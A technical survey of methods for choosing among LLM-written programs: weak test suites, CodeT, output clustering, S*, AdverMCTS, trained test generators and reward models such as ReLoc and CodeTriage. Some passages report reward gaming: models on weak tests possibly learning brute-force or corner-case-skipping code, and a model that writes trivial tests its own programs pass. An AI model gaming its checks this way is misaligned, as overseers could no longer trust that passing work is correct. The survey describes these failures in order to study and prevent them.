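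The closest equivalent for code comes from *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), a report on NVIDIA models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Adding problems with faulty or unverified tests made training level off early. Adding problems with weak tests, including some from DeepCoder's training data, caused a sudden drop in test accuracy midway through training. The developers suspected that the model had learned to ignore corner cases or write brute-force programs, but did not confirm this. The added problems may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

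Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends more on whether the model can learn to cause errors than on how often they occur. By that standard, a suite without large inputs is riskier than one that misses a few unrelated corner cases, because a model can write brute-force programs for many problems.

Most of this evidence comes from small models. Stronger suites helped models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, and the sudden drop occurred in a project whose largest model had 14 billion. Zhang found almost no harm, but only tested models with 1 to 1.5 billion. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and few trained models had more than 32 billion parameters. No published experiment appears to have compared training on weak and strong suites at the scale of the leading models of 2026. The effect could be larger at that scale, since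 Iyengar found that wrong programs from stronger models pass weak tests more often.

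## Getting more signal by adding tests

If a few public tests leave candidates tied, running more tests may separate them. A language model can easily write new inputs. For the knapsack problem, it only has to invent a capacity and a list of items. But a test also needs the correct output, and finding that for a new input means solving the problem. Software engineers call this the oracle problem.

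During training, developers usually have a correct reference solution and can run it on any input to get the expected output. A system searching for a program has no such solution. It can have the model predict the output, compare the candidates' outputs, or look for inputs on which candidates disagree and then decide which output is right.

### Agreement between programs and generated tests

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, had one model write both the programs and the tests. On HumanEval they sampled 100 programs and up to 500 tests per problem, each with an input and a predicted output. Because many predictions were wrong, CodeT does not rely on the number of passes alone:

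1. It runs every program on every test.
2. It puts programs that pass exactly the same tests into one group.
3. It scores each group by multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests they pass.
4. It submits a program from the group with the highest score.

For example, two programs that pass the same three tests score 6, while a single program that passes four tests scores 4. The method assumes that the model samples programs and tests independently, and that wrong programs rarely agree by chance.

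The table gives pass@1 for code-davinci-002, an early OpenAI coding model.

| Benchmark | Random sample | CodeT |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 47.0% | 65.8% |
| MBPP | 58.1% | 67.7% |
| APPS, introductory | 27.2% | 34.6% |
| APPS, competition | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| CodeContests | 0.7% | 2.1% |

The researchers removed the examples from the problem statements, so the baseline is a random program rather than one that has passed public tests. A system that already filters by public tests would probably gain less.

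The assumptions fail when the model misreads a problem. One HumanEval task asks for a list in descending order if the sum of its first and last values is even, and in ascending order otherwise. Four programs from a weaker model summed the whole list instead. They passed 138 generated tests and scored 552 (4 × 138), while three correct programs passed 158 tests and scored 474 (3 × 158). With this model, 53 of the 164 problems had a correct program among the samples but not in the top-scoring group. Chen and colleagues attributed about 80% of these cases to the model's failure to understand the problem.

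They call a test toxic if the reference solution fails it but at least one generated program passes it. Such a test can rank a wrong program above correct ones. A test whose wrong expected output matches no candidate's output doesn't change the ranking, because every candidate fails it.

CodeT is still a common baseline. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) allowed it up to 500 tests per problem on HumanEval+ but only 100 on LiveCodeBench, where longer problems make tests take more computation to generate. Test generation was the main source of CodeT's extra computation. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses the same kind of agreement to discard invalid tests rather than to select programs.

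### Grouping programs by their outputs

A system can generate only test inputs, so that it doesn't have to predict the correct outputs. It runs every candidate on these inputs, clusters the candidates whose outputs are identical, and submits one from the largest cluster. AlphaCode chose its submissions this way. If each input has only one valid answer, all correct programs fall into the same cluster, while wrong programs will hopefully be spread across many smaller ones.

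Incorrect programs sometimes produce the same wrong output. Suppose the only public knapsack test has capacity 5 and items (3,7) and (4,6), and ten candidates pass it. Four use the greedy method, three are correct, and three have the loop error that can use an item twice. The model then generates three inputs.

| Input | Greedy (4 programs) | Correct (3 programs) | Loop error (3 programs) |
|---|---|---|---|
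| Capacity 6, items (4,9), (3,6), (3,5) | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| Capacity 4, items (2,5), (2,3) | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Capacity 5, items (3,6), (5,8) | 6 | 8 | 8 |

The largest cluster is the greedy one, so the system submits a wrong program. More inputs would not help, because the four greedy programs use the same method and give the same output as each other on every input.

CodeT's score could rank the correct programs above the greedy ones here. The greedy group has 4/3 as many programs as the correct group, so the correct group scores higher if it passes more than 4/3 as many generated tests. Whether it does depends on how many of the predicted outputs are right.

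### Similar behaviour instead of identical behaviour

*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* argues that a system should also count partial agreement. The similarity of two programs is the share of tests on which they behave alike, and a program's score is its total similarity to all the candidates, including itself. In the example, a correct program agrees with each greedy program on one input out of three, and with each loop-error program on a different one. Greedy and loop-error programs never agree. The scores are

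- correct: 3 + 4 × 1/3 + 3 × 1/3 = 5.33
- greedy: 4 + 3 × 1/3 = 5
- loop error: 3 + 3 × 1/3 = 4

A correct program now comes first. Each kind of error leaves some outputs right, and two different errors seldom produce the same wrong output, so the correct programs get partial support from both wrong groups. That support would not be enough if five programs were greedy, three were correct and two had the loop error. The greedy programs would then lead the correct ones 6 to 5.33.

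The paper's main mathematical argument concerns noise. Suppose two programs agree on a random test with probability μ, and the system runs m independent tests. The signal-to-noise ratio of an estimate is its squared mean divided by its variance. For the share of tests on which the programs agree, it is

mμ / (1 − μ)

For a strict estimate, which is 1 if they agree on every test and 0 otherwise, it is

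μ^m / (1 − μ^m)

With μ = 0.9 and m = 10 tests, the ratios are 90 and 0.54. The paper proves that the first ratio is always at least m² times the second. One unusual test can separate two programs under the strict rule, but it changes the share by only 1/m.

A precise estimate of similarity is not necessarily a good estimate of correctness. In the experiments, strict grouping had a slightly better rank correlation with correctness, although partial agreement generally chose better programs. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, on 143 quantum programming problems, CodeT solved 51.3% with strict grouping and 54.1% with partial agreement. A method that used only agreement between programs solved 47.7% with strict grouping and 47.1% with partial agreement. Choosing the program with the highest average pass rate on the generated tests also solved 54.1%, so agreement between programs added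 nothing on these problems.

### Clustering on easy and hard problems

Choosing from the largest cluster works well when correct programs are common. In *S∗*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried it with 16 samples per problem on LiveCodeBench. It raised the share of problems solved from 47.4% to 55.9% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and from 76.5% to 81.6% for o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model.

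Adding tests can be useless on much harder problems. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) built GenCluster, a system for the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for secondary school students. GPT-OSS-120B wrote 5,000 programs for each subtask. It also wrote 100 programs that generate inputs and 100 validators that check whether an input is legal. The system collected 100 inputs that at least 75% of the validators accepted.

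The system clustered the programs by their outputs, then ran a tournament between the clusters. From each cluster, it picked the program with the longest written reasoning and matched it against those picked from ten other clusters. The model read both programs in each match and chose a winner. The system then submitted programs from the clusters with the most wins, up to the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem. The table compares this method with other ways to choose submissions from the same programs.

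| Method | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Random programs | 300.10 |
| Largest clusters first | 299.87 |
| Clusters ranked by votes for each output | 314.22 |
| Clusters ranked by tournament | 446.75 |

The tournament score was high enough for a gold medal in 2025, when the best silver medallist had 436.72 points. Choosing by cluster size did no better than choosing at random, which Samadi and colleagues attribute to the rarity of correct programs on such problems. Ranking by votes, which also credits partial agreement, helped only a little.

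Clustering still made the tournament smaller, since the model judged one program per cluster instead of thousands. But the comparison did not include a tournament without clusters, so it does not show how much the clusters contributed. The contest also reports a score after each submission, so a correct program did not have to be ranked first, as it would for a system that can submit only one program. In 35 of the 39 subtasks, the best program was in one of the top 50 clusters.

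Adding test inputs left fewer clusters that mixed good and bad programs, but it also made the clusters smaller and more numerous, so the best one was harder to find. The process used about 7.3 billion tokens for the programs and as many again for the tournament.

OpenAI used a similar design for o1-ioi, a model specialised for the same contest. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how the system sampled 10,000 programs per subtask and clustered them by their outputs on 256 generated inputs. The system ranked clusters partly by whether their programs passed the public tests, and lowered a cluster's score each time it submitted a program from that cluster.

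### Choosing between two outputs

S∗ also starts with clusters but doesn't use their size. It takes one program from each of two clusters and prompts a model for inputs that should make the programs behave differently. It runs both programs on these inputs and gives the outputs to the model, which chooses the better program. The final answer comes from the cluster that wins the most comparisons.

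Judging two outputs can be much easier than predicting one. For the first input in the knapsack example, the greedy program prints 9 and the correct program prints 11. To reject 9, the model only has to find that the two items of weight 3 fit together and are worth 11. It doesn't have to prove that 11 is the best possible value. Rejecting the loop-error program's 12 is harder because the model has to check that no legal choice of items reaches that value, but this is manageable with three items. If the model gets both comparisons right, a correct program wins even though its cluster is smaller than the greedy one.

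Li and colleagues compared this with other ways to choose among the same programs, using GPT-4o mini as the judge and test writer. Every method first removed programs that failed the public tests.

| How the program was chosen | Written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | By Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | By GPT-4o mini | By QwQ-32B-Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests only | 42.3% | 54.6% | 54.1% | 64.3% |
| Most generated tests passed | 42.3% | 57.8% | 55.2% | 65.9% |
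| LLM reads the code | 42.3% | 55.5% | 56.3% | 68.6% |
| S∗ | 44.5% | 58.3% | 57.3% | 69.7% |

S∗ beat the next-best method by 0.5 to 2.2 points on every model. Generating complete tests with predicted outputs also helped slightly in this experiment, though less than S∗. The four results for generated tests average 55.3%, which is 1.5 points higher than with public tests alone. The paper says that generated tests gave no improvement, but it bases this on an average of 53.1%, which doesn't match the four results in that row. The researchers ran each experiment once, so the smallest differences may be chance.

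### The attacker in AdverMCTS

S∗ looks for distinguishing inputs after it has finished writing programs. AdverMCTS does this during the search, so that new tests can also influence which programs it writes next. It runs a second tree search, the attacker, alongside the main one:

1. The attacker starts once the main search has collected at least two programs that pass every test so far.
2. A model reads the problem and the collected programs, then proposes a testing strategy, such as trying the smallest legal input. These strategies form the attacker's tree.
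3. The model writes several inputs for the strategy, and the system runs the collected programs on each.
4. An input earns a divergence reward if at least two programs give different outputs. The system scales the reward by the number of distinct outputs, keeps the input with the highest reward, and updates the attacker's tree.
5. The arbiter, another call to the same model, reads the problem, the input and the competing outputs. It chooses the correct output or rejects the input as invalid or ambiguous.
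6. The input and the chosen output become a new test. The system subtracts 0.1 from the value of the reasoning steps behind each program that fails it.

In the knapsack example, the input with capacity 6 would earn the highest divergence reward because it produces three different outputs, while the other two inputs produce two each.

With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the attacker raised pass@1 from 43.44% to 49.67% on APPS and from 31.00% to 38.00% on TACO. These gains were about half as large as those from giving the same search the full test suite. On TACO, though, PG-TD reached 35.0% without any extra tests. The attacker uses additional computation, but Li and colleagues report that AdverMCTS with 16 rollouts solved more problems and used fewer tokens than the search without an attacker with 32.

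The gain depended on most parts of the design.

| Version | APPS | TACO |
|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 43.4% | 31.0% |
| Attacker picks branches at random | 43.7% | 32.3% |
| Attacker samples tests without a tree search | 45.7% | 34.0% |
| Attacker cannot see the programs | 46.0% | 34.7% |
| Majority vote in place of the arbiter | 43.7% | 32.7% |
| Full AdverMCTS | 49.7% | 38.0% |

Replacing the arbiter with a majority vote removed nearly the whole benefit. On TACO, 79.88% of the tests had the correct expected output with the arbiter, but only 37.88% did with the vote. The vote has the same weakness as choosing the largest cluster, and the attacker makes it worse by selecting inputs on which the programs disagree. In the knapsack example, the vote would give the right answer for the second and third inputs but wrongly choose 9 for the first, which has the highest divergence reward.

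The new tests caught 165 of 291 pseudo-correct programs (56.7%) and wrongly rejected 16.1% of the correct ones. Removing every program that failed a new test would have raised the share of correct programs from about 48% to 65%. This is a useful improvement, but more than a third of the remaining programs would still be wrong.

Raising the attacker's budget from one to two rollouts per step of the main search increased pass@1 on the hardest APPS problems from 31% to 36%, but larger budgets brought no further gain and sometimes lowered the results. This is probably because the divergence reward is itself a proxy. It is high for any input that makes programs disagree, including borderline inputs for which the problem statement defines no clear answer. A longer search finds more of these inputs, and the arbiter has to reject them all.

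### When bad tests are worse than few tests

The paper that defined revision distance reports results for a hill-climbing search on LiveCodeBench. The search solved 33.5% of the problems when its score was the public pass rate, but only 29.0% when tests written by an LLM were added. Errors in generated tests can do more damage in such a search than in S∗, because the score picks the program to revise at every step. The search also had a fixed budget of about 7,000 tokens per problem, so if the tests counted towards it, they left fewer tokens for revisions.

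The knapsack example shows how one extra test can help or harm. The ten candidates tie on the public test, so a random choice is correct 30% of the time. Suppose the model adds the input with capacity 6 and predicts its output.

| Predicted output | Programs that pass | Chance of choosing a correct program |
|---|---|---|
| 11 (right) | The three correct ones | 100% |
| 10 (wrong, and no program prints it) | None | 30% |
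| 9 (wrong, from greedy reasoning) | The four greedy ones | 0% |

The last row is a toxic test. Such tests are a particular risk when the same model writes the programs and the tests, because it can make the same mistake in both.

How much accuracy a test needs depends on how many of the tied programs are correct. Let s be that share, a the probability that the prediction is right, and t the probability that the test is toxic. If a right prediction removes every wrong program and a toxic one removes every correct program, the extra test changes the chance of a correct choice by

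a(1 − s) − ts

When s is 30%, the test helps if a is more than 0.43 times t, but when s is 85%, a has to be more than 5.7 times t. Bad tests are therefore most harmful when a strong model is solving easy problems, because a random choice among the tied programs would usually be correct.

Requiring a perfect score on generated tests is risky too. If each test independently has a 20% chance of a wrong expected output, a correct program passes all five of five tests only 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

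Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CVeDRL*, derived a bound on how accurate predicted outputs must be for a system that picks the program with the most passes. With N programs, of which a share q is correct, and M independent tests, the probability p that an expected output is right must satisfy

p ≥ (1 + √((2/M) · ln(N(1 − q)/(1 − q′)))) / (1 + c)

Here q′ is the desired probability of choosing a correct program, and c is the average branch coverage, the share of a program's alternative paths that the tests run. The formula fits a simple model in which a correct program passes a test with probability p and a wrong one passes with probability 1 − pc. The difference, p(1 + c) − 1, must be large enough to distinguish from random variation.

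Suppose N is 16, q is 0.2, q′ is 0.9 and coverage is complete. With ten tests, the expected outputs must be right 99% of the time, but with a hundred, 66% is enough. If coverage drops to 80%, the requirement for a hundred tests rises to 73%.

These figures are optimistic for real tests. The bound assumes that errors are independent, but tests based on the same misunderstanding can all favour the same wrong program. It also equates coverage with the chance of exposing a bug, but a program can run a faulty line and still print the right answer. In the loop-error program, every test with an item that fits runs the faulty loop, but the output is wrong only if reusing an item gives a better total.

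### Training a model to write tests

Several groups have used reinforcement learning to train models to write better tests. Reference solutions in the training data solve the oracle problem during this stage, because developers can run them to check every predicted output.

*ATGen* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a problem and a wrong program, and asks it to write a test consisting of one input and its expected output. The reward has three equally weighted parts: one for a correct expected output, one for a test that the wrong program fails, and one for the right format. The model can earn the second part only if the expected output is correct, since otherwise it could make any program fail by making up an expected output.

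A fixed collection of wrong programs soon becomes too easy for the model to expose. When the model can already expose a program, ATGen samples new solutions from GPT-4o mini and looks for a replacement that passes the model's current test but fails the human-written tests. ATGen samples solutions instead of asking for deliberate bugs because invented bugs may not resemble the mistakes that models make.

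On 911 pairs of problems and wrong programs, 36.99% of the tests written by the 7-billion-parameter version of ATGen had the correct expected output and exposed the bug. UTGen, an earlier model of the same size that learned from fixed examples, reached 16.24%. Nearly two thirds of ATGen's tests still had a wrong expected output or missed the bug.

In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a code model and a test model against each other. A single model that writes both code and tests could earn reward by writing trivial tests that its own programs pass. Earlier systems prevented this by hiding the program from the model when it wrote tests, but then the tests could not target particular bugs. With separate models and opposite rewards, the test model can read the code without being rewarded for trivial tests.

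The test model's reward is the average of two scores. One is the share of its tests that are valid. The other is

(h − n + 1) / 2

where n is the program's pass rate on the new tests and h is its pass rate on a stored collection of tests that earlier programs failed. If the program passes 60% of the stored tests and 40% of the new ones, this score is 0.6. The code model's reward is the average of the same two pass rates, so it also loses reward if it repeats an old mistake.

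When the test model predicts a wrong output for a usable input, Code-A1 replaces it with the reference solution's output. The resulting code models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, matched or outperformed models trained on human-written tests. This is good evidence that a model can learn to find useful inputs, but weaker evidence for test generation during a search, where no reference solution is available to correct the outputs.

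CVeDRL is much smaller, with 0.6 billion parameters, and its reward depends on branch coverage. A test that crashes or contradicts a correct solution gets a negative reward, while a valid test's reward increases with the number of branches it runs. The reward rises steeply near full coverage because a linear reward led the model to write tests for ordinary inputs and neglect boundary cases. *RM -RF* (2026) describes a model that predicts whether a test will run and whether it will increase coverage, without executing anything. Screening tests this way takes less compute, but coverage alone does not show that a test's expected output is right.

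### When disagreement cannot help

AdverMCTS, S∗ and output clustering all need candidates that behave differently. If all ten knapsack programs used the same greedy method, they would form a single cluster. No input would earn a divergence reward, so AdverMCTS would add no tests and its final ranking would still be a tie. This is realistic, since Ma and colleagues found that wrong programs written by LLMs tend to fail in similar ways. Sampling from different models or asking for different algorithms makes a shared error less likely.

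A test with an output predicted by the model can catch an error that all the model's programs share, but only if the prediction is correct. For small inputs, a system could instead have the model write a slow program that tries every combination of items, and use its outputs as the expected outputs. Such a program is often easier to write correctly than a fast one. This does not help with inputs that are too large for the slow program to finish, or when the model has misunderstood the problem statement.

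Disagreement is also of little use when every candidate fails the public tests. The AdverMCTS attacker never starts in this case, because no program enters the collection. A system could still compare the failing programs' outputs, but these programs are all already known to be wrong. The right output for a new input would show only which programs happen to be right on that input, not which is closest to a correct program. In the original knapsack example, a third test favoured the greedy program because it happened to give the right output.

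## Training a model to rank candidates

Extra tests can separate tied candidates, but during a search the system has to predict the correct outputs for those tests. A trained reward model avoids this by scoring each candidate from its code, so two programs that fail every test can still get different scores. However, developers have to collect labelled programs to train the model, and the model makes its own mistakes.

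### Three targets for a ranker

Reward models for code differ in what their training labels measure:

- whether a complete program is correct;
- whether a reasoning step is sound, meaning that it tends to lead to good programs;
- how many revisions a wrong program needs before it is correct.

The greedy knapsack program (A) and the dynamic program with the loop error (B) are both wrong, so a perfect correctness model would score them equally, as the tests did. A real correctness model would score them slightly differently, but it isn't trained to favor the one that is easier to fix. A step model could give a low score to A's plan to sort items by value per unit of weight. A model of revision distance should rank B first, because B needs only a corrected loop.

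Correctness is the natural training target for choosing the final program, since a nearly correct program still counts as wrong. Revision distance is a better target for choosing which program to revise next.

### How ReLoc learns revision distance

Lyu and colleagues defined revision distance for their system ReLoc (short for revision local search), which they presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. The training data for its reward model comes from the labelled trees described earlier, which have three revisions of each wrong program and a depth of five. The researchers pair each program with its parent, its own revisions and its siblings (the other revisions of its parent), and keep the pairs in which the two programs have different revision distances. They then train the reward model to give the higher score to the program with the smaller distance.

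Pairs come from the same small part of the tree because hill climbing mostly compares revisions of a single program. Two programs that never led to a fix both have infinite distance and don't form a pair, so a tree without a correct program adds nothing to the training data. The hardest problems are therefore missing from the training data.

The training uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn paired comparisons into scores. If the reward model gives programs a and a′ the scores R(a) and R(a′), the predicted probability that a is closer to correct is

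P(a ≻ a′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(a) − R(a′))))

Training maximises the average logarithm of this probability over pairs in which a is actually closer. If B scores 1.5 and A scores 0, the predicted probability that B is closer is 82%. Adding 10 to both scores leaves that probability unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

Lyu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 872,000 pairs they collected from 511 LiveCodeBench problems and 4,000 TACO problems. The model reads the problem statement and the program but not the execution feedback.

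During the search, if any candidate in the current round passes all the public tests, ReLoc gives every other candidate a score of minus infinity and ranks the passing ones with the reward model. If none passes them all, the reward model ranks every candidate. Partial pass rates have no effect. In the knapsack example with the extra test that A passes and B fails, a search guided by the pass rate would drop B, but ReLoc could still keep it.

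When the published algorithm updates its best program so far, it can replace one that passed every public test with a later one that failed a test but got a higher score from the reward model. This weakness arises because the algorithm applies the gate only within each round and compares programs from different rounds only by score.

### The same search with six scores

To compare six scores, the researchers ran the same hill-climbing search with each one. Every run started with five drafts, generated three revisions per round, and could use about 7,000 tokens per problem. The table shows pass@1 on 268 LiveCodeBench problems and 200 TACO problems.

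| Score | LiveCodeBench | TACO |
|---|---|---|
| Public pass rate | 33.5% | 10.3% |
| Pass rate with LLM-written tests added | 29.0% | 8.4% |
| Self-evaluation by the LLM, with generated tests | 29.3% | 9.2% |
| Skywork-27B, a general reward model | 31.9% | 9.4% |
| Correctness model, 7B | 35.9% | 9.7% |
| Revision-distance model, 7B | 38.4% | 13.3% |

The plain pass rate beat three of the five alternatives on both benchmarks, and on TACO it also beat the correctness model. A score that distinguishes more programs therefore does not always guide the search better. Skywork-27B can give almost any two programs different scores, and it is nearly four times as large as the other two reward models, but it guided the search less well than the pass rate on two or three public tests.

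Search using the revision-distance model solved about 13 more LiveCodeBench problems and 6 more TACO problems than search using the pass rate. It also solved about seven more problems on each benchmark than search using the correctness model, which has the same size and architecture as the revision-distance model. This supports the idea that favoring wrong programs that are easy to fix improves search, though the differences are small enough that repeated runs would be useful.

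The search procedure also contributed on LiveCodeBench. Best-of-N sampling with the same token budget solved 30.2% of problems, hill climbing with the plain pass rate solved 3.3 percentage points more, and the reward model added another 4.9. On TACO, best-of-N solved 10.8%, slightly more than hill climbing with the pass rate, so the whole gain came from the reward model.

Removing the execution feedback from ReLoc lowered its result from 38.4% to 34.8% on LiveCodeBench and from 13.3% to 11.4% on TACO. The reward model doesn't receive this feedback, so the drop must come from worse revisions, which limit even a good ranker because it can only select from the programs that the language model writes.

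The reward model also worked without retraining when GPT-4o wrote the programs. On LiveCodeBench, ReLoc solved 44.2% of problems using an average of 8,700 tokens each, compared with 42.7% and 16,700 tokens for PlanSearch and 41.8% and 12,200 tokens for best-of-N. The lead over PlanSearch is only about four problems, so the lower token use is the clearer benefit. The experiment did not include hill climbing by pass rate with GPT-4o, so it does not show how much the reward model contributed.

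### Ranking edits before writing the programs

ReLoc scores a revision after the language model has written it, whereas CodeTriage, which Sharony and colleagues introduced in October 2026, chooses an edit before the model writes the code. For each failed program, a repair model writes a diagnosis and proposes three edits in words, such as "make the capacity loop count down". CodeTriage ranks all the untried edits in the search, including those for older programs, and the repair model then writes a new program only for the top-ranked edit.

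The ranker is a model with 0.6 billion parameters. It takes as input the test output, the diagnosis, the proposed edit and four numbers: the program's pass rate, its depth in the tree, its share of failed tests and its length. It predicts how many revisions are needed to reach a correct program through this edit, counting the edit itself.

#### Branches without a fix

The training trees are only four revisions deep, so many branches end before anyone can tell whether they lead to a fix. ReLoc gives the last wrong program in such a branch an infinite distance, even if one more revision would have corrected it. CodeTriage instead treats the depth of the branch as a lower bound on the distance. If the tree had room for two revisions and neither level contained a fix, the distance is more than two. Medical researchers call such data censored and treat patients who are still alive at the end of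 a study the same way.

The ranker outputs a probability for each distance from 1 to 4 and one for anything longer. Let p_t be the probability of distance t, and let F(m) be the probability of a distance of at most m. The training loss for an edit is

- −log p_t if the tree contains a fix at distance t;
- −log(1 − F(b)) if it contains none within the remaining depth b.

Suppose the predicted probabilities for distances 1 and 2 are 0.3 and 0.2. If no fix appears within two revisions, the loss is −log(1 − 0.3 − 0.2) = −log 0.5. Training then lowers these two probabilities but does not treat the edit as one that can never lead to a fix.

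Leaving these branches out of training made the predictions much less reliable. The average gap between the predicted and actual chance of a fix within the remaining depth rose from 0.068 with the full method to 0.172.

An edit's priority is the average of F(1), F(2) and so on up to F(b), which favours edits that are likely to lead to a fix sooner. Suppose two revisions are left. An edit with a 0.4 probability of leading to a fix at the first revision and 0.1 at the second gets a priority of (0.4 + 0.5)/2, or 0.45. An edit with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6 gets only (0.1 + 0.7)/2, or 0.40, although it is more likely to lead to a fix overall (0.7 against 0.5).

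#### Results against REx and AB-MCTS

The main comparison replayed each method on 5,001 recorded trees, all containing a fix, from 982 problems that were not in the ranker's training data. The table gives averages up to the first correct program. For AB-MCTS, it shows the better of two versions on each measure.

| Method | Revisions | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| CodeTriage | 11.54 | 14,960 |
| AB-MCTS | 14.59 | 18,120 |
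| REx | 14.92 | 17,030 |
| Random choice | 16.54 | 18,980 |
| Highest pass rate first | 17.01 | 17,180 |

CodeTriage needed 21% fewer revisions than AB-MCTS and 12% fewer tokens than REx. Always continuing from the program with the highest pass rate took more revisions than choosing at random, even though these pass rates came from full test suites. But on 99.7% of the trees, this method made the same choices as always continuing from the deepest program, so its poor result may come from going too deep too soon.

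Most of CodeTriage's advantage came from the text. On a separate set of trees, the full ranker needed 11.80 revisions, compared with 14.38 without the proposed edit in its input and 17.14 with only the four numbers. Those numbers are the same for all three edits to a program, so a ranker cannot use them to choose among the edits.

In one recorded search, three revisions of the same program passed 5, 5 and 3 of the 7 tests. Only the one that passed 3 led to a fix within the search tree. CodeTriage found the fix after 14 revisions, while AB-MCTS needed 40.7 on average.

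Sharony and colleagues also trained versions with a Bradley-Terry loss. A ranker that learned only from pairs of edits to the same program needed 13.32 revisions, while one that learned from edits across the whole search needed 12.20. CodeTriage needed 11.79 in the same test. Local pairs like ReLoc's thus prepare a ranker less well for a search that has to compare distant parts of a tree.

The gains were much smaller with eleven repair models not used in the ranker's training. With 16 revisions per problem, CodeTriage solved 84.8% and REx 83.8%. Averaged over all budgets up to 36 revisions, CodeTriage's success rate was 0.9 points above the best existing method for each model. The gain was 2.1 points for the weakest repair model and almost nothing for the strongest. The eleven models fixed about half of the programs on the first revision whichever method chose the edit, which left less room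 for improvement.

### Scoring reasoning steps

Reward models that score individual steps work well in mathematics, where a step often contains a partial result that is right or wrong. A step in planning a program may be only an instruction such as "sort the items first", and whether that is a mistake depends on the rest of the program.

In *CodePRM*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) first trained a model to score reasoning steps, using the usual method for mathematics. The model took the problem and the reasoning as input and was trained on labels of 0 or 1. It did no better than random scores at choosing among up to 16 programs.

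Their second model also takes as input the program generated from the reasoning and its execution feedback. The label for a step is the average pass rate, on the private tests, of the programs generated from it. A step that led to programs with pass rates of 100%, 90% and 20% would get a label of 0.7.

This version did much better. When it picked the best of 16 programs written by GPT-4o-mini, it solved 54%, 52% and 23% of the problems at the three APPS difficulty levels. Skywork-PRM-7B, an existing step model of the same size, solved 38%, 35% and 17%. The new labels were probably not the main reason, since pass-rate labels and 0/1 labels led to similar shares of solved problems in a separate test. Untrained LLMs also judged steps better when they could read the feedback.

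However, the feedback shows whether a program passed the public tests, so some of the gain could come from those results and not from better judgement of the reasoning. The best-of-N experiments did not include selection by public pass rate as a baseline, which would have tested this.

In a tree search, CodePRM also chooses which steps to rewrite after a program fails. With GPT-4o-mini, this method solved 62, 57 and 29 out of 100 problems at the three levels. RethinkMCTS, which rewrites steps without a trained step model, solved 59, 49 and 28.

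#### Mixing the pass rate with an LLM's opinion

Lin, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *RPM-MCTS*, avoided training a step model. They collected 82,923 partial solutions from 11,038 solved problems, and their search gives a new step a higher score if it resembles one of these. After completing a program, it computes the value

Q = γ · (public pass rate) + (1 − γ) · (LLM score)

where γ sets the weight of the tests. The LLM score can separate programs that fail every test, but it can also override a test result. If both parts have equal weight, a program that passes all the public tests and gets an LLM score of 0.3 has a value of 0.65. One that passes half of them and gets an LLM score of 0.9 has a value of 0.70, although it is certainly wrong. ReLoc's gate rules this out within a round.

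With Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model, the method raised the average result on six benchmarks from 64.6% to 72.3%. Lin and colleagues tried four changes to the method. Removing the public test results hurt results the most, while removing the library of solved problems lowered the average by only about 1 point. An earlier tree search they tested, SRA-MCTS, relied on the model's own scores and averaged 61.7%, less than a single answer without search. This was partly because the model gave near-perfect scores to its plans for easy problems and stopped too soon.

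### Choosing among programs that pass

*MARTI-MARS²* uses a reward model only at the end of a search. Its method, MARS²-T+, collects the programs that pass all the public tests and submits the one this model scores highest. The reward model is an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model further trained to predict whether a program will pass the private tests.

The researchers measured its accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random correct program scores higher than a random wrong one. Random scoring would give 50%. Training raised the AUC from 73.0% to 79.3% on one set of programs. Training with a Bradley-Terry loss, which ReLoc used, instead lowered it to 66.7%, so that loss is not safe in every setting.

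The next table shows what the reward model added on 175 LiveCodeBench problems, where two models together wrote 60 programs per problem. The basic search submits the last program that passed the public tests.

| Models writing the programs | Basic search | With reward model | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B pair, no joint training | 57.2% | 57.1% | 69.7% |
| 8B pair, trained with shared parameters | 57.2% | 59.4% | 72.6% |
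| 8B pair, trained with separate parameters | 61.7% | 62.3% | 75.4% |
| 14B pair, no joint training | 62.9% | 63.4% | 74.9% |
| 14B pair, trained with separate parameters | 68.9% | 68.6% | 79.4% |

On average, the search found a correct program but submitted a wrong one for 12.8% of the problems. The reward model recovered only 0.6 of those 12.8 percentage points. Its AUC probably overstates its usefulness here, because many wrong programs have obvious faults and the public tests have already removed those. The remaining wrong programs look much more like correct ones.

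### Scoring patches to whole repositories

Software engineering agents fix an issue in a real project by writing a patch, a set of changes to the repository. Testing a patch requires a working copy of the project with all its dependencies, and the available tests may not cover the issue. Several groups have therefore trained models that score patches without running any code.

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to read the full record of an agent's work on an issue and judge whether the issue is fixed, answering YES or NO. The score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. Picking the highest-scoring of 32 attempts raised the share of SWE-bench Verified issues solved from 51.6% to 62.0% for Qwen3-Coder-Flash and from 67.0% to 74.6% for the larger Qwen3-Coder-Max.

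The scorer in *SWE-World* (2026) first writes a simulated test report and bases its score on that. Choosing among eight attempts, it raised the share of solved issues from 55.0% to 68.2%, while two earlier scorers reached 59.4% and 59.6%. This suggests that predicting test results is easier to get right than judging a long record directly.

Scoring can also be fast. *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (2025) reports that its scorer takes about a second per patch, while running tests takes minutes. But *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) warns that scorers that don't run code can be less reliable and sometimes respond to style instead of function.

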